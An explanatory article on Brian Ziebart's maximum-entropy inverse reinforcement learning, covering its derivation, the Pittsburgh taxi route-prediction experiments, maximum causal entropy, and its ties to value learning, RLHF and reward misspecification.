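# Brian Ziebart and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a basis for value learning

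## Who is Brian Ziebart, and what problem does inverse reinforcement learning pose?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions by how desirable they are. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this rule and computes how to act. Brian Ziebart, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), is the lead author of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), which introduced one of the field's best-known methods. Ziebart wrote the paper at Carnegie Mellon University with Andrew Maas, J. Andrew Bagnell and Anind Dey.

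Ziebart took his first degree in computer engineering at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and the theme of his later work already appears in a 2005 paper. With Dan Roth, Roy Campbell and Dey, he built a learning service for rooms full of networked devices. People in such a room know when they want the lights dimmed, but they cannot express that as a function of sensor readings. So users demonstrated how sound and lighting should change with the people present and the software running, and the system learned the rule from their demonstrations. According to Ziebart's old Carnegie Mellon page, which also summarises this project, he finished his doctorate in December 2010. His supervisors were Bagnell, a roboticist, and Dey, who works on human–computer interaction. His thesis was on maximum causal entropy, which extends the 2008 idea to settings where information arrives gradually.

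Ziebart joined UIC in 2012 after postdoctoral work at Carnegie Mellon, according to UIC Today's *Computer scientist honored with NSF CAREER award*. The award gave him $500,000 from the US National Science Foundation's top programme for young researchers. He is now a professor at UIC. His faculty profile lists a best-paper award at the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning and grants including one from the Future of Life Institute for safer learning. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave the 2008 paper its 2024 Classic Paper Award, which goes to the paper that the judges consider most influential from one chosen conference year, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the AAAI2024 award winners* (2024).

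### A driver as a decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) can describe a driver's morning commute from home to work with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The states are the stretches of road the car can be on, and the actions are the turns the driver can make at the end of each stretch. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. In this example every outcome is certain, because a left turn always puts the car on the road to the left. The rewards are mostly negative, because driving takes time, uses fuel and causes stress. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. An optimal policy yields the highest total reward.

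One commuter's log is far too thin to price every street separately. IRL methods therefore usually describe states by features, which are measured properties such as road type or the presence of a left turn, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If *f* is the list of a route's feature totals and θ the list of weights, the reward of the route is θ·*f*. Here are three invented routes:

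| Route | Motorway miles | Local-road miles | Left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose this driver counts a motorway mile as one minute, a local mile as two minutes and a left turn as one minute. Route A then totals 13 minutes, B 15 and C 14, and a driver who counted exactly this way and had no lapses of attention would take A every day. IRL reverses this calculation. The learner has the map, the features and some demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions), and has to find θ. Suppose the demonstrations cover ten mornings, and the driver took A on five of them and B on the other five.

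### Why infer a reward at all?

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) doubted that a programmer could simply write the weights down. Both could drive, but neither felt able to state exactly how a good driver weighs following distance against speed, lane position and distance from pedestrians. They observed that, in practice, engineers adjust a hand-written reward repeatedly until the machine behaves as intended.

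Another option is to skip rewards and train a classifier to copy the driver's next action in each state. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) tried this in *Maximum Margin Planning*, for route planning over terrain that a helicopter had scanned with a laser. Their classifier typically predicted the teacher's next step correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes still matched the teacher's poorly. A route has many steps, and if errors are independent, a classifier that is right 85 per cent of the time gets twenty steps in a row right only about 4 per cent of the time.

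A learned reward also remains useful when the map changes. If a bridge on route A closes, a copied habit of turning towards the bridge is useless, but the reward weights still rank the remaining roads. Abbeel and Ng chose to learn the reward because they considered it the most compact and transferable description of a task.

This matters for value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from evidence such as their behaviour instead of being given a fixed goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, starts from the premise that an autonomous system can be helpful and safe only if its values align with those of the people around it. If two competent drivers cannot write down the reward for driving, it seems optimistic to expect anyone to write down the reward for everything else people care about. But value learning requires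 more than imitation. An imitator needs to behave well only where the demonstrator did, while a system that acts on inferred values in new situations needs those values to be at least roughly right, which is difficult for IRL to achieve.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

If every weight in θ is zero, all three routes score zero and tie for best. The driver's log is then optimal, but so is any other log, including one from a driver who only circles the car park. Researchers call a problem like this ill-posed because it has many solutions and no built-in way of choosing between them.

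Ruling out the all-zero answer does not help much. If the driver chooses optimally, routes A and B, each taken five times, must have the same total. One set of weights that achieves this counts a motorway mile as one minute, a local mile as a minute and a half and a left turn as one minute, so both routes total 12 minutes. Another counts a mile of either kind as one minute and a left turn as two, and both routes again total 12. A learner cannot tell from the log which set describes the driver, but the difference matters in a town with a nine-mile motorway route and a seven-mile local one, neither with any left turns. There, a driver who dislikes local roads takes the motorway, at 9 minutes against 10.5, while one who dislikes left turns takes the local road, at 7 against 9. A learner that had settled on the wrong weights would have seemed correct in the first town but would send its user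 the wrong way in the new one.

More mornings of the same commute would not fix this, because the reward function in plain IRL is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not single it out. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

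### What the methods before 2008 did about it

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They began by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the condition. Relabel the actions so that the policy takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for that action and Pₐ the table for some alternative *a*. Let *R* list the reward of each state, let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and let *I* be the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative *a*,

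(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the policy collects from that state onward. The inequality therefore compares the value of where the chosen action leads with the value of where the alternative leads. *R* = 0 satisfies the inequality, as does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies it.

Because the condition is linear in *R*, linear programming can search the whole set of rewards that satisfy it. Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among them. They preferred rewards that put the chosen action as far ahead of the second-best as possible, and they penalised large rewards, which pushes the reward in most states to zero. But nothing in the driver's behaviour shows that their real preferences are sparse, or that the second-best turn is much worse than the best. The theorem also assumes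 that the behaviour is optimal, which is often untrue of human commuters. Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as a problem for later work.

Abbeel and Ng gave up on recovering the true reward and asked only for behaviour that would score as well under it. Their approach is feature matching: the learner's behaviour must have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. Write μ for the learner's average totals and μ_E for the expert's, both with later steps discounted. If the reward is linear in the features, the expected reward of any policy is θ·μ, and the guarantee takes one line:

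|θ·μ − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

provided that the weights have length at most 1 and the two lists of totals lie within ε of each other. The learner never has to know θ. Whatever the expert's weights are, matching the totals earns nearly the same reward.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one and computes the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then solves the MDP for those weights, adds the resulting policy to the list, and repeats until the margin falls to ε. The result may be a mixture, in which case the learner picks a policy from the list at random at the start of each trip. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a highway simulator with five driving styles, and one of them demonstrated each style for two minutes. One style was to avoid collisions above all, and another was to hit as many cars as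 possible. The algorithm reproduced the character of all five. The weight on collisions was about −0.08 for the careful driver and +0.23 for the reckless one. These weights are sensible, although the theory doesn't guarantee anything about them.

In the commuter example, the average totals in the log are 4 motorway miles, 4 local miles and 2 left turns, exactly the totals of route C. A learner that takes C every morning therefore matches the features perfectly without ever taking a route the driver took. A learner that takes C on some fraction of mornings and splits the rest evenly between A and B also matches them, so there are infinitely many solutions. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that this ambiguity in feature matching is separate from the ambiguity in the reward, and that Abbeel and Ng had proposed no way to resolve it. All these policies earn the same reward, so the choice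 among them hardly matters for imitation, but it matters a great deal for predicting the driver. Feature matching also guarantees only that the learner does as well as the driver. If the true costs are the 13 and 15 minutes of the first example, the driver wastes two minutes every other day, and a learner that matches the totals wastes just as much on average.

Ratliff and colleagues returned to seeking a single set of weights, and borrowed the idea of a margin from classification. In maximum margin planning, the demonstrated route must score better than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how bad a mistake the alternative is, as measured by a loss function the designer supplies. A route that strays a little from the teacher's may therefore score almost as well, but a completely different one must score clearly worse. This requirement excludes the all-zero reward whenever some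 set of weights can meet it. On satellite images, the method learned to keep to the roads after seeing one example path, and to hide among the trees after seeing a different one. Both behaviours carried over to a new part of the map. Ratliff and colleagues said they took no view on whether a real reward lay behind the teacher's choices, and used the weights only to produce the right routes.

The method has difficulty with inconsistent demonstrators. To match the commuter's log, A must beat B by a margin on five mornings and B must beat A by a margin on the other five, which no weights can satisfy. The method penalizes violations rather than forbidding them, and it also prefers small weights. If every wrong route counts as an equally bad mistake, the best compromise for this log is therefore to set all the weights to zero, which is the degenerate answer again. Ziebart and colleagues made the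 general version of this objection and added that the situation arises often, either because people are imperfect or because the features miss part of what they respond to.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), accepted that the evidence usually can't identify a single reward function, and computed a probability distribution over reward functions. They start with a prior, which is how plausible each reward function is before any data, and update it on every observed action. The update needs a model of how the expert chooses, and in theirs the probability of action *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp(α Q\*(s, a)). Q\* is the total reward available if the expert takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, and α represents confidence in the expert's skill. Later writers call an expert who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational. The expert can make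 mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so a log split between routes A and B is consistent with the model and is evidence that the routes are close in value.

Ziebart and colleagues disliked models in which options compete only at each junction. Suppose the road forks as the driver leaves home. One branch runs straight to work and the other forks again later, giving three equally good routes. The junction-by-junction model gives the direct route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. On the way home, the forks fall in different places, so the probabilities change even though the driver's preferences have not. Under this model, the most rewarding plan need not even be the most probable one. And if the driver in fact uses the three routes equally often, a learner with this model will rate the direct one as less attractive than the others, only because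 of where the forks are. Whether that is a flaw depends on how drivers choose. Someone who decides one turn at a time, and ignores what comes after a tie, would produce the frequencies the model predicts.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey had already sketched their alternative in an extended abstract for a 2007 workshop, with the same title as the later full paper. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that average feature totals match, and with it the guarantee. They proposed choosing the maximum-entropy distribution from all the probability distributions over whole routes that meet this requirement, because it assumes the least beyond the totals.

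## How does the maximum-entropy method infer rewards from behaviour?

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a probability distribution contains. For a distribution P over paths it is

H(P) = −Σ P(path) log P(path),

which is zero when one path is certain and largest when every path is equally likely. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that anyone who knows only certain averages should adopt the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with them. In the 2008 method, the paths are complete journeys through an MDP and the averages are the feature totals of the demonstrations.

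### From averages to probabilities

Write f(path) for the feature totals of a path and μ_E, as before, for the average totals in the demonstrations, this time without discounting. Ziebart and colleagues maximise H(P) under two constraints:

Σ P(path) f(path) = μ_E and Σ P(path) = 1.

The usual technique for such problems attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Let θ be the list of multipliers for the features and λ the multiplier for the second constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(path) is zero:

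−log P(path) − 1 + θ·f(path) + λ = 0.

The log-probability of a path is therefore θ·f(path) plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(θ·f(path)) over all paths, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since θ·f(path) has the same form as a path's reward, the multipliers can serve as reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

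This formula is the Boltzmann-rational rule applied to whole paths. Ramachandran and Amir had assumed the rule for single actions, while here it follows from the constraints. The derivation supports the formula as a cautious prediction, but treating θ as what the driver actually wants also requires assuming that drivers choose roughly as the formula describes.

The learner still has to find θ. Maximising entropy under these constraints turns out to be equivalent to choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is θ·μ_E − log Z, and its gradient is

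μ_E − Σ P(path) f(path),

the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals the model expects. When outcomes are certain, this function has no false peaks, so a learner that keeps following the gradient uphill reaches the best fit. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that the action-level models lack this property. At the top the gradient is zero, the totals match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

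Suppose a driver has three routes that take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and in ten trips uses them 7, 2 and 1 times respectively. Travel time is the only feature, and its average over the ten trips is 10.4 minutes.

| Route | Driver | Model, weight 0 | Model, weight −1 | Model, weight −1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70% | 33% | 67% | 68% |
| 11 minutes | 20% | 33% | 24% | 24% |
| 12 minutes | 10% | 33% | 9% | 8% |
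| Mean | 10.4 | 11 | 10.42 | 10.4 |

At weight 0 the gradient is 10.4 − 11 = −0.6, so the learner lowers the weight, which increases the penalty per minute. At −1 per minute the gradient is about −0.02, and at −1.06 it reaches zero. The fitted model matches the mean but not quite the shares, because only the mean constrains it.

The commuter who split ten mornings between routes A and B is a harder case. The maximum-entropy method assigns routes A, B and C a probability of one third each. Weights of zero produce this prediction, but so do both of the rival sets of weights that fitted the log earlier, since each gives the three routes the same reward. In this example, the method narrows infinitely many possible predictions to one, but more than one reward still produces that prediction.

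### Computing the gradient on a real map

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so no computer can list every route across a city. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by splitting the computation into a backward pass and a forward pass.

The backward pass starts by giving the destination a Z of 1. It then moves outwards from there. If action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, then

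Z(s, a) = exp(reward of s) × Z(s′),

and Z(s) is the sum of Z(s, a) over the available actions. Z(s) therefore adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths from *s* to the destination without listing any of them. Dividing Z(s, a) by Z(s) gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*.

The forward pass places all the probability at the starting point and moves it along the roads one step at a time, according to these action probabilities. The total probability passing through each state is the expected number of visits to it. Multiplying these visits by each state's features and summing over states gives the expected feature totals, the missing half of the gradient. The learner then adjusts θ and runs both passes again.

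The backward pass also avoids the problem with forks, by adding up every route beyond each branch. If each of the three equally good routes in the earlier example has reward *r*, the direct branch contributes exp(*r*) and the branch that forks again contributes 2exp(*r*). The driver takes the direct branch a third of the time and the other branch two-thirds of the time, so each route has a probability of one third in either direction of travel. The action-level model gives the direct route a probability of one half because it compares only the best route beyond each branch.

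Counting whole paths also makes the model sensitive to how someone drew the map, though in a different way. If the map records the direct road as two parallel carriageways, there are now four paths, and the model assigns half the trips to the direct road instead of a third, even though the driver has gained no real option.

### Pittsburgh's taxi drivers

To test the method, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their MDP had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. They divided the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. The 22 features measured a path's miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and counted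 its turns by type. They used one set of weights for all drivers and destinations. To save time, they limited the learner to a fixed class of reasonably good paths.

Each model received a trip's origin and destination and had to predict the route.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
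| Action-level model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-level model, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy's gain is statistically significant but modest. Its predictions match about one percentage point more of the route's distance than the best rival's, and only 6.4 points more than a rule that learns nothing about drivers and always predicts the fastest route. Its advantage is larger in the probability it gives to the path a driver actually took. The average log-probability of that path was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action-level model. If these are natural logarithms, maximum entropy typically gave the path nearly three times as much probability. Maximum margin planning can't be compared on this measure because it doesn't produce probabilities.

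Better features helped more than the better inference rule. In their 2009 review, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues reported a version that also accounted for the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. It matched 82.6 per cent of route distance, and 61 per cent of trips almost completely. Models that predicted each turn from the frequency of past turns matched only about 62 per cent of distance, well below the fastest-route rule. Such models have little data on rarely used junctions, whereas a weight on left turns applies at all of them.

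Because the method gives a probability to every path, it can also guess where a driver is going. Suppose the driver has travelled from A to B. Bayes' rule gives

P(destination | path so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination).

The ratio rises when the driver has made efficient progress towards a destination. Suppose two places are each 10 minutes from A, and after a few minutes the driver is 7 minutes from the first and 12 from the second. At a weight of −1 per minute, and counting only the quickest route to each place, the ratios are exp(3) and exp(−2). If both places were equally likely at the start, the first is now about 150 times as likely as the second. Ziebart and colleagues compared these predictions with those of Predestination, an earlier system that measures a driver's efficiency by travel time alone. Their method did somewhat better in the first 10 to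 30 per cent of a trip and again near the end.

### When outcomes are uncertain

A left turn always leads to the same road, but many actions have uncertain results, and for those the 2008 paper offered only an approximation. Ziebart and colleagues imagined that nature decides in advance where every action would lead. Given those decisions, the problem has no randomness left and the path formula applies. Averaging over every possible set of decisions is generally intractable, however, so they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set. The result multiplies the old formula by the chances of the outcomes along the path:

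P(path) ≈ (exp(θ·f(path)) / Z) × the product of the transition probabilities.

This works badly for gambles. Suppose a person can have a sure reward of 1, or an even chance of +3 or −3, which is worth 0 on average. The backward pass gives the sure option a weight of exp(1), or about 2.7. It gives the gamble ½exp(3) + ½exp(−3), or about 10.1, nearly all of it from the lucky outcome. The model predicts that the person gambles about 79 per cent of the time. Rescaling the rewards does not fix this, since the predicted probability of gambling never falls below about 49 per cent at any scale, and so the model cannot describe someone who usually declines such a bet.

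Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the error to the way the old model handles chance. In effect, its agent chooses the next state, "paying" a penalty of log P(s′ | s, a) for the choice, when in reality chance decides. Their repair changes the quantity to maximise. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given only the states and actions so far:

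H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ, A₁,…,Aₜ₋₁).

Ordinary conditional entropy would let each action depend on the whole sequence of states, including those still to come. Maximising causal entropy under the same feature-matching constraint leads to a pair of equations, which the learner solves backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The probability of action *a* in state *s* is then exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) is a "soft" maximum, a little higher than the best available Q. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum turns the equations into value iteration, the textbook method for computing an optimal policy. The first equation corrects the 2008 recursion by averaging the values of the possible next states instead of their exponentials, which let a small chance of something very good outweigh everything else. In the example, Q is now 0 for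 the gamble and 1 for the sure reward, and the predicted share of gambles falls to about 27 per cent. The two recursions agree when outcomes are certain, so the taxi model needs no correction.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any predictor that uses only the information revealed so far, provided that the transition probabilities are known and the behaviour has the stated feature averages. Log-loss is the average of −log of the probability that a predictor gave to what the person actually did. This guarantee covers predictions and does not show that θ is what the person cares about.

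The 2010 experiments all used simulated behaviour. In the first, the method learned costs from five clumsy attempts to hover a helicopter. Measured by the true cost, a controller built from the learned costs did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, while one built with maximum margin planning did poorly. In the second, three agents chased and fled one another on a four-by-four grid where moves could fail, and the causal model predicted their actions consistently better than a model with the older treatment of chance.

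The third experiment is closest to value learning. A simulated mechanic tested and replaced parts until a car started. Each action had a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration, and the weights on these features could in principle distinguish an honest mechanic from a greedy one. The causal model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even when the causal model had a tenth as much training data. Ziebart and colleagues reported only the accuracy of the predictions, not whether the learned weights revealed whose interests the mechanic was serving.

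In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart developed the principle for decisions, control and games with several players. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey published a journal version, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, in 2013.

Another problem with the original model is that its published algorithm and the version in a corrected 2010 manuscript compute the expected feature totals only approximately. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) showed this in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Ziebart confirmed it to them. In their counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, so actions make no difference and all states would receive equally many visits. The algorithm's forward pass gives this result whatever the rewards, but the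 2008 path formula assigns higher probability to paths through rewarding states. An exact algorithm for the 2008 model therefore also reproduces the model's optimism about luck.

Even so, exact computation helped. On FrozenLake, a small grid world with unreliable moves, Snoswell and colleagues measured how much value an agent loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. The average loss was 55 with their exact algorithm, 634 with the 2008 version and 597 with the corrected one. They did not include maximum causal entropy, so the comparison does not show which model to use when outcomes are uncertain.

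They also tried taxi data from Porto, where the published 2008 algorithm matched only about a tenth as much route distance as their own algorithm or a simple shortest-path rule. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results. Unlike the Porto test, the Pittsburgh study considered only reasonably good paths, which may have hidden the problem.

### Pedestrians, pointing and games

The same approach works for other purposeful movement. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, predicted where people would walk so that a robot could reach its goal without getting in their way. Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, predicted walking paths from video, using the soft value equations and features such as grass, cars and sidewalks. Their model learned that people prefer sidewalks to car parks, even when cutting across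 is shorter, and it could forecast a walker's likely path to a destination after seeing about a third of the walk. Weights learned in one scene did slightly better in a second scene than weights learned there, which Kitani and colleagues attributed to the first scene's larger training set. Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell (2012) predicted which target a computer user was aiming for by treating past cursor movements as approximate solutions to a control problem.

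Games need a different constraint, because the best action for one player depends on what the others do. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) replaced feature matching with a condition on regret, which is how much a player could gain by switching actions while the others carry on as before. Under every set of weights, the predicted play must have no more regret than the observed play, and maximum entropy then selects one prediction among those that qualify. In a simulated rush hour, seven drivers each chose among four routes, which gives over 16,000 joint outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while estimating the frequency of each outcome needed about 10,000 observations to overtake it. The method could also predict traffic after the city added a new highway, which cannot be done with frequencies from the old network.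 Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) applied an extended version to real data on hotel chains entering markets in Texas.

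## How did alignment research use the method, and when does it infer the wrong values?

The 2008 method needs someone to choose the features in advance, and its two passes have to cover every state, neither of which is practical for a robot that relies on a camera. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues were among those who extended the method to nonlinear rewards (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*). In 2015, Wulfmeier's team replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The learning rule hardly changes. When the demonstrators visit a state more often than the model predicts, the learner adjusts the network to raise that state's reward.

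Guided cost learning (2016), by Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, avoids the passes over every state by estimating Z from a sample of movements. Adversarial IRL (2017) trains one network to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's behaviour, and trains the learner to make the two indistinguishable. The reward comes from the first network. These methods can find rewards that depend on things nobody specified as features, but when the reward function is more flexible, more rewards can explain the same behaviour.

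Alignment researchers changed the kinds of evidence a robot uses to infer what people want. In the cooperative IRL of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows it at the start. The person may then do better by teaching the robot than by performing the task well. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues adapted maximum causal entropy to a robot that sees only the results of people's behaviour. If the robot finds a vase intact in the middle of a busy path, it can infer that people have been taking care to walk around it.

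### Two older formulas

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use one formula, taken from earlier work, for all these kinds of evidence. A person picks option *c* from a set of options with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option in the set and β measures how consistently the person picks better options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best option. For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have taken. For the robot in the room, they are all the states the room could have been in by now.

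This is the Boltzmann-rational model that Ramachandran and Amir used. It follows from a choice rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, and did not come from Ziebart. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists Ziebart's maximum-entropy derivation as one of several justifications for the model.

The formula that developers use to train language models on comparisons is older still. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952:

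P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with two options and β = 1. For both demonstrations and comparisons, only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. To learn from a demonstration, the learner needs Z, which sums over everything the person could have done, whereas a comparison involves only one alternative to the chosen option. This difference matters a great deal for text, because the language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or pieces of words, which allows roughly 10⁵¹ possible ten-token replies.

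In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two replies is better, and the developer fits a reward model to their answers with the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to the original model. The optimal model gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its reward, which is the maximum-entropy formula with a starting distribution added. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that fitting the reward model is the two-option case of IRL when the starting distribution is uniform, so preference training is closely related to Ziebart's method, though it did not develop from it.

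Comparisons pooled from several people can form a cycle even when each person is consistent. Zeng and colleagues imagine three people who each rank three answers in a different order. Two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of rewards can reproduce these majority preferences. If the three people supply equal amounts of data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, although each person has a clear favourite.

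### IRL for language models

A language model fits the MDP framework. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action leads to only one possible next state, so the 2008 model and its causal successor give the same results. Developers usually train language models to copy example replies, however, and use only comparisons between replies to fit a reward model. Zeng and colleagues instead infer a reward from the examples. They treat each example as better than the model's own reply to the same prompt, fit a reward to these pairs, train the model on that reward, and repeat.

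They tested this on a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, that had already learned to copy the examples. This model scored 5.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. One round of IRL raised the score to 6.33 and a second to 6.60. A rival method that trains on the same kind of pairs without a separate reward reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two. In another test, Zeng and colleagues fitted one reward model to comparisons alone and another to comparisons and examples together, an approach that Li and colleagues had introduced. The combined model picked the better reply 72.6 per cent of the time, against 71.2 per cent for the model fitted to comparisons alone. It did better on reasoning questions and slightly worse on difficult chat.

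These results suggest that inferring a reward makes better use of examples than copying them does. They provide little evidence about human values, because other language models wrote the example conversations and GPT-4 made the comparisons.

Other recent work focuses on the reward itself. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that current methods tie what a system learns about safety to one model. They propose learning the reward separately, so that people can inspect it, correct it and reuse it with the next model. Their proposal is an untested research plan. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to make the inferred values explicit, though they do not work with language models. They learn a separate reward for each named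 value and then the weight that each agent puts on it, in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose a person chooses between crisps and fruit every afternoon and takes the crisps 80 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann-rational model,

β × (reward of crisps − reward of fruit) = log(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39.

If β is 1, the crisps are worth 1.39 more than the fruit. If the person is twice as consistent, with β = 2, the gap is only 0.69. Observing more afternoons would help determine the product of β and the gap, but never either one separately. If the person reaches for the crisps out of habit and values both snacks equally, the true gap is zero and both answers are wrong.

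Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best for one person, but the scale of the rewards matters when a system weighs one person's interests against another's. A learner that assumes the same β for everyone will infer that an erratic person cares less about everything than a methodical person does.

Some other changes to the reward also leave behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where Φ can assign any number to each state and γ is the discount factor. With no discounting, this could mean a bonus of 5 for entering the city centre and a penalty of 5 for leaving it, which cancel out on any trip through the centre. Another change moves reward between outcomes that the person does not control. Suppose a road is icy on half of all mornings, and the driver finds out only after turning onto it.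 A reward of zero whether or not there is ice produces the same driving as a reward of +5 for ice and −5 for a clear road.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that for the Boltzmann-rational and causal-entropy models, these are the only two kinds of change to the reward that cannot be detected from behaviour, once β or its equivalent is known. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the same environment, so a learner with unlimited data and a correct model of the person gets that ranking right. The ranking is no longer guaranteed to be right if the environment changes. If the city starts gritting the icy road so that it is clear every morning, one of the two rewards still gives the road zero and the other now gives it −5.

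### When the model of the person is wrong

No one has a correct model of human behavior, so it matters how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for three standard models under two criteria for success. Under the weaker criterion, the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one, and under the stronger, it must rank all policies in the same order.

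| Model the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and it can fail even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

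The Boltzmann-rational model is thus the most forgiving of the three. Ziebart and colleagues' model adds up all the routes beyond a junction, so it expects people to favour branches with many options. They counted this as a strength, but it can lead to the wrong inference. Suppose one branch has a single route and the other has ten, each better than the single route by one unit of reward. A person who compares only the best route on each side, with β = 1, takes the branch with ten routes 73 per cent of the time. A causal-entropy learner would expect that branch to get 91 per cent of trips even if all eleven routes were equally good. It therefore infers from the 73 per cent that the ten routes are worse, and recommends the wrong branch.

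All three models also depend on the right discount factor and transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a tiny error in either can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. However small the error, there are cases where the distance is at least about 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal.

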